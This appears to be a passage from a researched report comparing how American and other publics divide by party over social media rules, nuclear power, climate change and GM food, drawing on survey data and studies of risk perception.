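The disagreement among experts has not produced a similar one between the parties. In a 2023 Pew survey, 81% of American adults wanted platforms to require parental consent before a minor could open an account, and 71% wanted them to verify users' ages. The parties are close enough in size that support for parental consent could not reach 81% without a majority in each.

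Politicians from both parties have acted to protect minors on social media. In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over harm to children. The Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024. Republican Florida barred children under 14 from having accounts, and Democratic New York and California restricted "addictive" feeds for minors. In 2025 Virginia, with a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor, set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s.

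The main obstacle to state laws has been the constitutional right to free speech. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has persuaded judges to block several of them. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-verification law during a legal challenge, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Juries have been less sympathetic to the companies. On 24 March 2026 a jury in New Mexico found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety. The next day a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for addicting and harming a young plaintiff, KGM. *The Case Against Social Media* (After Babel, 2026) says thousands of similar cases will follow. The verdicts do not settle the scientific dispute. Jurors in Los Angeles had to decide whether the products probably harmed one person, and they saw internal company documents that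 researchers had long lacked.

Australia has gone furthest. With support from both main parties, its parliament passed a law in November 2024 that raised the minimum age on ten platforms from 13 to 16. The law took effect in December 2025, and by mid-January platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million Australian accounts. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of them must have had several accounts. The total is evidence that the companies acted, but it doesn't measure how many teenagers opened new accounts, moved to other apps or felt any better. Orben is on the academic group advising the official evaluation, according to the Science Media Centre (2026). Because the law covers nearly everyone of the same age, it could test Haidt's claim about group effects, which experiments on individuals cannot, though there is no identical country without the law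 for comparison. In March 2026 the World Happiness Report listed Denmark, France and Spain among the countries planning similar rules.

### The same platforms, divided parties

Americans are much more divided over content moderation, meaning platforms' decisions about which posts to remove or make less visible. In another Pew survey from 2023, 70% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans said the government should restrict false information online even if this limited freedom of information. The figures were 81% and 48% for restrictions by technology companies.

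Republican Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing some political posts, while Democratic California passed one in 2022 that made platforms report how they handle hate speech and disinformation. Republican officials also sued the Biden administration for pressing companies to take down posts about COVID-19 and elections. When he returned to office in January 2025, Trump signed an order against what he called federal censorship. That month Meta announced it would end its US fact-checking programme, which many conservatives had seen as biased.

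Kahan's theory of cultural cognition fits this contrast fairly well. Both parties can blame a large company for harming a child without discrediting their own supporters. But when someone in authority decides what counts as misinformation, one party's supporters often have posts removed and are told they are wrong. The technology and the companies are the same in both disputes, so they cannot be what divides the parties.

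The agreement also weakens when protecting children requires judgements about content. Some gay and transgender groups feared that Republican officials would use the Kids Online Safety Act against material about gender. Republican leaders in the House feared that it would lead to censorship of conservatives, and the bill stalled there despite the Senate vote. The Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes, passed the House by 409 votes to 2 in 2025. There is far less room for political argument over what counts as an intimate image than over what content harms children.

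### Panics, and alarms that were right

Sceptics often describe the fear of social media as the latest of many fears about new media. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a four-stage cycle. First, the public becomes alarmed about a technology that children use heavily. Politicians then win credit for standing up to the industry but leave scientists to find a solution. The scientists have no theory from earlier technologies to build on, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether the new technology harms all children. Before they have better answers, everyone's attention shifts to a newer technology.

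In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the hundreds of children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for delinquency, which continued after legislators restricted comics.

Haidt and Rausch reply that parents in the 1950s were reacting to headlines, while today's parents see their own children change. But parents said the same about radio. A magazine of that era complained that radio "captures our children before our very eyes".

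A better objection is that a worry can fade without being shown to be wrong. Orben writes that evidence calmed none of these fears, and that society just moved on to the next technology. Later research on television is mixed. In 2008 Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found that early exposure to television had slightly raised American children's test scores, while a 2019 study of Norway found that commercial television had lowered young men's scores.

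The list of panics is also selective, because people stop calling an alarm a panic once it proves justified. Few would now use the word for early warnings about cigarettes or leaded petrol. Orben quotes a 1935 list of inventions that had frightened parents, which includes the telephone, cheap paperbacks and the car. Car crashes later became a leading cause of death among American teenagers. The history of panics is a good reason to distrust alarm as evidence, but it is little help in judging whether a particular technology is safe.

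Orben favours acting before the evidence is certain, because by the time a technology's harms are clear, people may depend on it so much that controlling it is slow and expensive. Orben accepts that policy on new technologies may therefore have to be a gamble. Orben and Nathan Matias have since argued that research is too slow to keep up with digital technology. They suggest that regulators learn from chemistry, where an independent body ranks products by their potential for harm, giving companies a reason to develop safer ones (University of Cambridge). Haidt would also act before the science is complete, but would start by keeping children under 16 off the platforms.

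## Nuclear power and climate change

American Democrats have been less supportive of nuclear power than Republicans for about half a century, but the partisan gap has stayed moderate, and many Democrats have recently changed their minds. On climate change, supporters of the two parties gave similar answers in the 1990s but are now more than 50 percentage points apart.

### Why experts and the public ranked nuclear power so differently

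Research on risk perception grew largely out of the argument over nuclear power. In 1969 the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to use the risks society already tolerated to work out how safe a technology has to be. He estimated that people accept about a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein doubted that past behaviour showed what people found acceptable, so in 1978 they asked members of the League of Women Voters directly.

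The same researchers then had 15 professional risk assessors rank the 30 activities and technologies. League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts put it 20th, below swimming and bicycles. The experts' ranking closely followed the number of people each item killed in a year, and American nuclear power stations had killed very few people.

The League members knew this, and their average estimate of nuclear deaths in an ordinary year was the lowest for any of the 30 items. But when asked about a disastrous year, about a quarter gave answers that implied 100,000 deaths or more. Someone who expects such a disaster once a century should expect an average of 1,000 deaths a year, even if nobody dies in the other 99 years. So the high ranking came from people's beliefs about rare accidents as well as from dread.

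Experts thought such accidents far less likely. The US government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated that 100 reactors would have an accident that killed 1,000 or more people about once in a million years. Engineers had calculated this figure from the ways pumps, valves and operators might fail, and no amount of operating experience could confirm it. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after reviewers concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The experts were right about the safety record, but neither side could prove its view of the worst case.

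Gene Rowe and George Wright later warned against reading much into such comparisons. Fifteen experts from different fields are a very small sample, and they probably differed from the League members in many ways besides expertise, including sex and education.

### How opposition became a cause of the left

Both American parties supported nuclear power at first, and some conservationists welcomed it as an alternative to damming rivers. In 1966 the board of the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, accepted a reactor at Diablo Canyon in California in return for the protection of some coastal dunes. The decision split the club. Its director, David Brower, resigned in 1969 and founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power. The Sierra Club came out against new plants in 1974.

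By then opponents were objecting to more than the risk of accidents. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins argued that nuclear power would bring a centralised society run by specialists, while solar power and conservation would leave decisions with ordinary people. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader organised national meetings of opponents. In 1977 police arrested more than 1,400 protesters at a building site in Seabrook, New Hampshire, many of whom had learned their methods in the civil rights and anti-war movements. The 1980 Democratic platform promised to retire nuclear plants as alternatives became available, while the Republican candidate, Ronald Reagan, supported building more.

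This history fits Douglas and Wildavsky's cultural theory, since many opponents of nuclear power distrusted big business and rule by specialists. But reactors were just as large and centralised in France, where the Communist Party supported them, and in Sweden, where the Social Democrats built them and the rural, non-socialist Centre Party led the opposition to them in the 1976 election. The technology's features made a dispute about values possible, but which party took which side depended on national politics.

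### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The two million people nearby received an average dose of about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and nobody died of radiation. About 140,000 people still left the area, after days of confused official statements. Slovic later used the accident as an example of a "signal". It alarmed people because it suggested that the operators did not understand the technology, so something worse could happen.

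In 1994, Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of American polls. They found that support for building more nuclear plants fell after Three Mile Island, that opponents usually outnumbered supporters from the early 1980s, and that the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 increased opposition further. The accidents were only part of the reason American utilities stopped building reactors. Orders had already collapsed in the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected.

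Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was the kind of accident that the League members had feared, though people still disagree about how many it killed. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people, while some other estimates reach tens of thousands. The higher figures mostly come from including people across Europe who received very small doses, and nobody can detect the resulting cancers among the millions that occur anyway. The disaster also changed party positions. Within months, West Germany's Social Democrats, who had supported nuclear power in government, called for a ten-year phase-out.

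The accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 had much less effect on American opinion. Gallup (2023) reports that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in a poll that ended five days before the accident, and the same share favoured it a year later. Support fell to 44% by 2016, but Gallup thinks low petrol prices are a more likely reason than the accident.

### Party support for nuclear power since 2009

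According to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S*, 61% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2025, one point below the record. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* (2025) asked about building more plants, and Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) asked whether the federal government should encourage nuclear power. These questions give different gaps:

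| Answer | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour nuclear energy (Gallup) | 2009 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| | 2023 | 62% | 46% | 16 |
| | 2025 | 74% | 46% | 28 |
| Favour more plants (Pew) | 2020 | 53% | 37% | 16 |
| | 2025 | 69% | 52% | 17 |
| Government should encourage it (Pew) | 2022 | 42% | 32% | 10 |
| | 2026 | 54% | 38% | 16 |

The partisan gap on Gallup's main question narrowed between 2009 and 2023 because support fell faster among Republicans than among Democrats. It then widened when Republican support recovered. But Gallup interviews only about 1,000 adults at a time. If 300 of them are Democrats and 300 are Republicans, the margin of error on a change in the gap is about 14 points, so either change could be due to chance. Pew's samples are several times larger, so the increase in the gap from 10 to 16 points on its question about government is probably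 real.

A gap can also narrow because support rises in the less favourable party. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 52% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power. Since 2021, the share had risen by 10 points among Democrats and 7 points among all adults. This implies a rise of about 4 points among Republicans, which would have narrowed the gap from about 16 points to 10. That change is also within sampling error, but Pew's larger surveys leave little doubt that Democratic support has grown. The share of Democrats who favoured more nuclear plants rose from 37% in 2020 to a slim majority in 2025.

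Concern about climate change probably helped to persuade people to support nuclear power. When Pew asked people their main reason for supporting or opposing it, 40% of supporters said that it was clean or low in carbon, and 44% of opponents named safety. Party cues also changed, as the Biden administration and members of Congress from both parties backed nuclear power. More recently, technology companies have wanted it for their data centres.

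The parties have moved further apart on wind and solar power. In 2020, 65% of Republicans told Pew Research Center that the country should prioritise renewable energy over fossil fuels, but only 28% did so in 2026, compared with 83% of Democrats. In Gallup's 2026 survey, the parties differed by 59 points on how much emphasis to give wind power and by 49 points on solar, so nuclear power, once the most controversial source of energy, now divides them less than any other. Opinion on nuclear power differs more between men and women than between the parties, with 74% of men and 44% of women favouring more nuclear plants in Pew's 2025 survey.

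More people also support nuclear power in general than support a plant nearby. According to Gallup (2026), 53% of adults would oppose a plant in their own area, down from 63% in 2001. Among Republicans, 59% favoured a local plant, while 59% of Democrats opposed one.

### How the parties moved apart over climate change

Climate change is the case people most often cite as a warning for AI, but it did not begin as a party issue. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that global warming had begun. George H. W. Bush, then the Republican candidate for president, promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". As president, he signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992, which set no binding limits on American emissions, and the Senate approved it with little argument.

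The prospect of binding limits was more divisive. In July 1997 senators voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration, whose best-known advocate on the issue was Vice-President Al Gore, still promoted a treaty that autumn. Jon Krosnick and colleagues interviewed Americans before and after this campaign. Average opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans moved away from it. The administration agreed to the Kyoto Protocol that December, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

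Some Republican leaders supported climate action for longer. John McCain ran for president in 2008 promising to cap emissions, and eight House Republicans voted for a bill to do so in 2009, but it did not pass the Senate. In the 2010 elections the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and big government, helped replace several Republicans who had wanted action. No Republican in Congress voted for President Biden's main climate law in 2022, and the second Trump administration has since reversed much of what it did.

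Public opinion polarised over the same period. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. In March 2026, 82% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said so, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) found a 54-point gap between the parties on whether human activity is the main cause. That gap had been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. The table adds a question on policy from the same Pew survey, reported in Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026), and one from Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025).

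| Answer | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming is due more to human activity (Gallup) | 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| | 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Worry a great deal (Gallup) | Average, 2009–2016 | 49% | 15% | 34 |
| | Average since 2017 | 69% | 11% | 58 |
| Warming is mostly due to human activity (Pew) | 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |
| Want more federal action (Pew) | 2026 | 87% | 31% | 56 |
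| There is solid evidence of warming (Muhlenberg) | 2025 | 94% | 52% | 42 |

The partisan gap over whether humans cause climate change grew by 42 points after 2001, with 24 points coming from a shift among Republicans and 18 from a shift among Democrats. By 2026 only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal about the climate, the lowest share Gallup has recorded.

Republicans are more divided than these figures suggest. In the Pew survey, 21% said that the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity and 37% said that it is warming because of natural patterns, so a majority accept that it is warming, consistent with the Muhlenberg figure. About four in ten Republicans under 30 accept that humans are the main cause, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over, while Democrats' answers vary little by age. If young Republicans keep their views as they get older, the gap between the parties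 should narrow slowly.

### Who moved first?

The sequence of events around 1997 suggests that leaders divided before the public did. Merkley and Stecula tested this over a longer period in *Party Cues in the News* (2020). They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a quarterly measure of climate scepticism from 2001 to 2014 and a yearly one from 1986. They used software to count the messages about climate change from each party's politicians in the news, and compared these counts with the polling measures.

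Messages from politicians were associated with later changes in climate scepticism, most strongly when the messages came from Democrats. Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans reacted against the other party's leaders rather than simply following their own. Someone who disliked Al Gore and heard about global warming mainly from him had a reason to doubt it. An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours technological answers to environmental problems, adds that coverage even in the main conservative outlets was more mixed than the usual story of climate denial implies.

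Two series can rise together without one causing the other, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans, which supported their account. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and the Republicans among them may not be typical. The result also doesn't rule out a role for the fossil fuel companies and think tanks that spent years casting doubt on the science. They may have influenced Republican politicians, whose positions Democrats then campaigned against.

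A comparison with evolution, another subject on which many conservatives reject the scientific consensus, provides more evidence for party cues. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that conservatives' attention to political news was perhaps the best predictor of their doubts about climate change, but was unrelated to their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should have made a similar difference to both.

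Democrats may soon provide a further test of whether their messages about the climate produce a backlash. Inside Climate News' *Are ‘Climate Hushers’ Lurking in the Democratic Party?* reports that some Democrats want the party to talk less about the climate and more about the cost of living, advice that Senator Sheldon Whitehouse rejected in January 2026. If the messages do produce a backlash, Republicans should become less sceptical as they hear fewer of them. The early signs conflict. The share of Republicans who told Gallup that the news exaggerates global warming fell from 78% to 71% in a year, which is within sampling error, while their worry about global warming fell to a record low.

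### Do politicians stir up the division when it suits them?

Politicians argue about climate change more at some times than at others, although polls make the divide look permanent. Leifeld and Fisher (2025), in *Up and Down With… Polarisation?*, compare two explanations of polarisation. On the "intrinsic" view, opposed beliefs about the climate have become part of people's identities, so division should persist or grow. On the "instrumental" view, politicians emphasise their differences when doing so rallies their supporters, so division should come and go.

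Leifeld and Fisher coded 1,150 testimonies to Congress during Barack Obama's presidency, recording whether each speaker accepted or rejected any of nine beliefs about climate science, economics and policy. They built a network showing which organisations agreed and which disagreed, then calculated how far it was from perfect polarisation, in which two camps of equal size agree on everything internally and on nothing with each other. They repeated the calculation for each week, using all the testimony from the surrounding 50 weeks.

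Polarisation peaked between May and September 2015, when Congress was arguing over President Obama's Clean Power Plan, a set of limits on emissions from power stations. A smaller peak came in February 2015 over the Keystone XL oil pipeline. Polarisation fell before the Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016 and was low during that summer's election campaign. Typhoon Haiyan, a severe cold spell in the United States and two major scientific reports all came in periods of low polarisation. Leifeld and Fisher conclude that politicians need an opponent to blame, which a storm does not give them. They found similar ups and downs in 5,256 newspaper articles from four swing states.

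Some of this pattern comes from the measure, which Leifeld and Fisher chose not to adjust for the number of speakers. A hearing with more participants on both sides therefore scores higher even if they disagree no more. They also matched events to peaks by eye and counted the Paris climate agreement as a domestic event because of Obama's role in it. The study gives good evidence that open conflict in Congress depends on the political calendar. It can't show that politicians' private beliefs came closer together in the quiet periods, and the gap among voters stayed very wide throughout.

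Events outside politics may still affect how much people talk and worry about the climate, though a hot year can raise concern without bringing the parties closer together. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), a study of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that attention to climate change responded to news stories and external events. Gallup found that worry rose by at least five points in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter.

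### Why better-informed people disagree more

Many scientists once assumed that people who doubted climate change did not understand the science. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) tested this in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*. They asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answer basic science questions, such as whether antibiotics kill viruses, and solve 14 numerical problems.

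Knowledge made almost no difference overall to how worried people were about climate change. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, less worried people got an average of 12.6 of the 22 questions right, and more worried people got 12.3. Values made a large difference, with egalitarian communitarians giving climate change an average risk score of 7.4 and hierarchical individualists giving it 3.15.

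The two groups were furthest apart among people who did well on the tests. As scores rose, concern rose slightly among egalitarian communitarians (r = 0.08) and fell slightly among hierarchical individualists (r = −0.12). If answers within each group have a standard deviation of 2.5 to 3 points, the gap between the groups is only about one point wider at one standard deviation above the mean test score than at one below. Most of the four-point difference is therefore present regardless of test score. The two groups were also further apart on nuclear power at higher scores.

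Kahan and colleagues suggested that it is sensible for an individual to hold the view that suits their group. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but an oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may lose friends. People who reason well are also better at finding grounds for their group's view. This is bad for everyone, because a society in which each person reasons this way will be slow to accept a real danger. They called this explanation provisional and said it needed experimental tests.

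Later research has supported the pattern more than the explanation. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found in 2017 that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more polarised over climate change, evolution and stem cell research. The 2026 Pew Research Center survey found something similar. Among Democrats, 63% of those with no more than a high school diploma said that humans were the main cause of warming, compared with 90% of those with postgraduate degrees. The share of Republicans who said so was about 20% at both levels of education.

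James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that people who sincerely want the right answer would show the same pattern if they trusted different sources. A conservative who reads a lot, for example, will have read more of the commentators conservatives trust. Tesler's finding about news suggests a similar explanation, since people who know a lot of science probably also follow politics more closely. Neither explanation assumes that people are protecting their standing in a group.

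Another objection is that the test included no questions about the climate. Jing Shi and colleagues surveyed people in six countries, including the United States and China, and found in 2016 that those who knew more about the causes of climate change were more concerned about it, even after allowing for their values. Worried people may read more about the subject, so this does not prove that teaching people about the causes would make them more concerned. Experiments are more encouraging. In 2018 Sander van der Linden and colleagues surveyed more than 6,000 Americans and told some of them that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing warming. Conservatives, including well-educated ones, raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and the gap between them and liberals shrank. However, this is a smaller step than accepting that humans are causing warming.

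### Disliking the remedy and doubting the problem

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had Americans read a statement that temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees Fahrenheit this century, together with a proposed solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much when the solution was government regulation, compared with 55% when it was free-market innovation. The choice of solution made little difference to Democrats' answers.

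Democrats can show the effect on other issues. In another of Campbell and Kay's experiments, people who favoured gun control rated violent burglaries as a less serious problem when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws. The samples were small, so the true effects may be well below 33 points. Readers may also have been judging the messenger, since attaching a policy to a scientific claim gives the policy's opponents a reason to suspect the claim.

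A larger 2015 experiment by Kahan and colleagues had a compatible result. American and English participants who first read about geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet with technology) were less divided over whether a climate study was sound than those who first read about stricter emissions limits.

Even politicians who dislike a remedy do not always come to doubt the problem. In *Where Does Political Polarization Come From?*, Fisher, Waggle and Leifeld analysed congressional hearings from the mid-2000s and found growing agreement on climate science, while speakers remained divided over the cost of limiting carbon dioxide and the choice of policy. The science was disputed again after the Tea Party's success in 2010. Conservatives' support for a remedy has not obviously reduced their doubt about the problem. Republican support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 points between 2020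 and 2025, but the share of Republicans who blame humans for warming is no higher than it was in 2016. This is a weak test, because Republican leaders mostly promoted nuclear power as a source of energy, not as an answer to climate change.

### Left and right in other countries

The American pattern is common but not universal. *Global Study Finds Trust of Climate Scientists Split Across Political Spectrum*, from Columbia University's Mailman School of Public Health, describes a study of 10,641 people in 26 countries, published in 2025. In 22 of those countries, people on the right trusted climate scientists less than people on the left did. In China and Indonesia, people on the left trusted them less, and in Egypt and Georgia political views made no difference. The link between political views and trust was strongest in rich, democratic countries with high emissions.

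The researchers offer several possible reasons. Parties in democracies compete in public, and fossil fuel companies have more reason to pay for misinformation where emissions are high. People in rich countries may also come to see science as less necessary for progress. The study covers only 26 countries, and most of the rich ones are also democratic, so it can't separate these explanations.

The exceptions also need some caution, because the sample averaged about 400 people per country and included too many young people and educated women. A correlation based on 400 people has a margin of error of about 0.1 in either direction, so a weak link could exist in Egypt or Georgia. "Left" and "right" also mean different things across countries. In China the left is closer to traditional state socialism, so a left-wing sceptic there may have little in common with a left-wing American.

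The effect of education also varies by country. Using surveys from 64 countries, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues found in 2021 that more educated people generally believed more in climate change, and that right-wing views weakened this effect mainly in highly developed countries. The finding that knowledge divides people may therefore be partly specific to countries where parties already disagree.

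Britain shows that a right-wing party can support climate action and later change course. Margaret Thatcher, a Conservative prime minister, warned of global warming in 1988, and only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act of 2008, which made emissions cuts a legal duty. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act.

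## Genetically modified food and nanotechnology

Campaigners have opposed genetically modified (GM) food since the 1990s, and some technologists once warned that nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, could destroy life on Earth. Neither technology divided American voters by party. Explaining why some risks, such as climate change and COVID-19 vaccines, became party issues requires comparing them with risks that did not.

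### Nine risks, three of them divided

In *On the Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge and Extraordinary Science Ignorance*, Kahan reports a survey of 1,800 Americans from April and May 2014. Respondents rated nine risks on a scale from "none at all" to "extremely high", and Kahan compared their ratings with a measure of political outlook that ran from very liberal strong Democrats to very conservative strong Republicans.

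| Risk | Correlation with political outlook | Variance explained | Equivalent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming | −0.65 | 42% | 45 points |
| Private gun ownership | −0.55 | 30% | 37 points |
| Fracking | −0.50 | 25% | 33 points |
| Each of the other six | About 0.1 or less in size | About 1% or less | About 6 points or less |

A minus sign means conservatives saw less risk than liberals. The last column uses the bell-curve conversion from the first section. For global warming, the share of people in the more worried half is 45 percentage points higher among the liberal half than among the conservative half.

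The other six risks were GM food, nanotechnology, artificial food colourings, artificial sweeteners, radio waves from mobile phones and magnetic fields from power lines. Some of their correlations were statistically significant, but in a sample of 1,800 even a correlation of 0.05 can be significant, and it corresponds to a gap of only 3 points. A correlation near zero also does not rule out every political pattern, because concern could be high at both political extremes and low in the middle.

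### The error of studying only famous conflicts

Most research on public disputes over science looks at well-known ones. Kahan calls this "ignoring the denominator", and statisticians call it selecting on the dependent variable, or choosing cases because they have the outcome one wants to explain.

In an invented example, misleading campaigns accompany all three of the divided risks and three of the six quiet ones. A researcher who studied only the divided risks would find a campaign every time and might conclude that campaigns cause division. Studying all nine would show that half of the risks with a campaign stayed quiet.

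Kahan uses issues that did not polarise the public to challenge four popular explanations for polarisation. One is that the public doesn't understand science. About half of Americans don't know that electrons are smaller than atoms, but they accept medical X-rays without political conflict. Another is that scientists explain themselves badly, though nobody has shown that they explained the hole in the ozone layer any better than global warming. A third is that people have turned against science itself. Kahan answers that support for research was high across the political spectrum, but this reply is weaker now than in 2014 because trust in scientists has become more partisan. The fourth is deliberate misinformation, and Kahan's main counterexample is GM food.

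The argument shows that none of these things is enough to divide people, but they could still be harmful. Misinformation might matter a great deal once a subject is already political, and Kahan accepts that it sometimes has an effect. Hardly anyone had a reason to start a partisan fight over sweeteners or power lines, so the lack of division over them proves little. GM food and nanotechnology are better tests because people did try to raise the alarm about them.

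### A food that people distrust and eat

More than 90% of the soybeans, maize, cotton and canola grown in the United States come from genetically engineered seeds, according to Pew Research Center. In 2016 the National Academies reviewed the evidence and found GM food as safe to eat as other food. In surveys that Pew published in 2015, 88% of scientists but only 37% of the public thought it safe. That 51-point gap was the largest on any subject in the surveys; the gap over whether humans are warming the planet was 37 points. In the same project, Pew found no significant difference between Republicans and Democrats on whether GM food is safe.

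The parties agreed just as closely a year later. In Pew Research Center's *The New Food Fights*, 39% of Republicans and 40% of Democrats said GM food was worse for health than other food, and 16% of each party cared a great deal about the issue. Kahan analysed a different survey and found that people on the right were slightly less likely to think GM crops were dangerous to the environment.

The share of adults who thought GM food was worse for health then rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. Pew Research Center's *Americans are narrowly divided over health effects of genetically modified foods* attributes the increase mainly to people with little knowledge of science. In 2018, women were 13 percentage points more likely than men to hold this view. The overall share was 51% in October 2019, according to the Pew figures in Genetic Literacy Project's *51% of Americans say GMO-derived food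 is unhealthy* (2020).

Kahan doubts that these answers mean much. One post on the Cultural Cognition Project's blog reads, "People don't have opinions on GM foods. They eat them." Fewer than half of Americans knew that shops sold GM food, and only a quarter thought they had ever eaten any. The Cultural Cognition Project explains that when people have to rate the risk of something they know nothing about, their answers scatter and average out near the middle of the scale. That might be why GM food scored higher than global warming, nuclear power and guns in a survey of 800 people described by the Cultural Cognition Project (2012).

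At least a minority of the public has real opinions about GM food. Among the 16% who cared a great deal about the issue in 2016, 75% thought GM food was worse for health, compared with 17% of those who cared little or not at all. They were also far more likely to say they had bought food labelled GMO-free (74% against 26%). Random answers would not produce this pattern. Most other people probably feel a vague unease. In 2025 the International Food Information Council (IFIC), which receives funding from the food industry, found that 20% of Americans had a favourable impression of biotechnology in food production, 37% had an unfavourable one and 43% had neither.

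### The labelling campaigns

Opponents of GM food spent $25 million on referendums to require labels in California, Washington and Oregon between 2012 and 2014, and lost all three. Kahan treats this as strong evidence that campaigners cannot easily create public fear, since these are liberal states and California rejected labels on the same day it voted for President Obama by more than 20 points.

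But labelling won at least 48% of the vote in each state, and in Oregon it lost by fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 1.5 million. Food and seed companies also spent much more than the campaigners, with about $45 million going to California alone. So the referendums don't show that voters were indifferent or that money has no effect.

A vote for labels also does not show that a person is afraid. In a 2015 survey by the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk, about 80% of Americans supported compulsory labels on food containing DNA, which almost all food does. In 2016 Congress passed a bill, with votes from both parties, that overrode the states' labelling laws and let companies disclose GM ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone. President Obama signed it, so voters looking to their party for guidance would have found leading Democrats and Republicans on the same side.

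Kahan attributes public calm about GM food to the way people normally learn from those they trust. Seeing a friend and a brother-in-law eat corn chips without worrying reassures them more than an expert report would. This explains why people keep eating GM food, but not why about half of them tell pollsters that it is worse for their health.

### The strongest opponents

In Fernbach, Light and colleagues' *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), 501 American adults rated their opposition to and concern about GM food from 1 to 7. They also rated how well they understood the subject, then answered 15 true-or-false questions on general science and genetics, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA.

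People who opposed GM food more strongly tended to think they understood it better but scored lower on science questions. With each extra point of opposition, self-rated understanding rose by 0.26 points on a seven-point scale, and the science score fell by 1.35 points out of a possible 45. The published statistics imply correlations of about 0.29 and −0.21. These tendencies are real but modest, so many strong opponents must know more science than many supporters.

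Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, objected on behalf of the campaign group GMWatch that the study seemed to confirm GM promoters' low opinion of their critics. A quiz about electrons and DNA may also be irrelevant to someone who opposes GM crops because of who owns the seeds. Fernbach and colleagues checked this in a follow-up survey, in which 73% of respondents gave food safety or health as their main reason. Among these respondents, too, strong opponents thought they knew more but scored lower. In France and Germany, strong opponents also thought they knew more, but their lower scores could have been due to chance.

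The researchers asked another 499 Americans about climate change and found that neither kind of knowledge was significantly related to rejecting the scientific consensus. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to reject it, whereas liberals, moderates and conservatives opposed GM food about equally. Knowledge seems to affect people's beliefs more when a subject doesn't divide them by party. Scientists also have a better chance of persuading people on such subjects, although the people who most need persuading are the least likely to think they need it.

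### Europe's opposition without a left–right split

European campaigners had far more success than American ones, although Kahan considers their investment comparable. The public became anxious, and GM products largely disappeared from shops. Timing may have helped. The first shipments of GM soya reached Europe in 1996, the year the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, so Europeans had a recent reason to distrust official assurances about food.

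Opposition to GM crops came from both left and right. Green parties campaigned against them, France's conservative government banned a GM maize in 2008, and Hungary's right-wing government wrote GM-free farming into the constitution in 2011.

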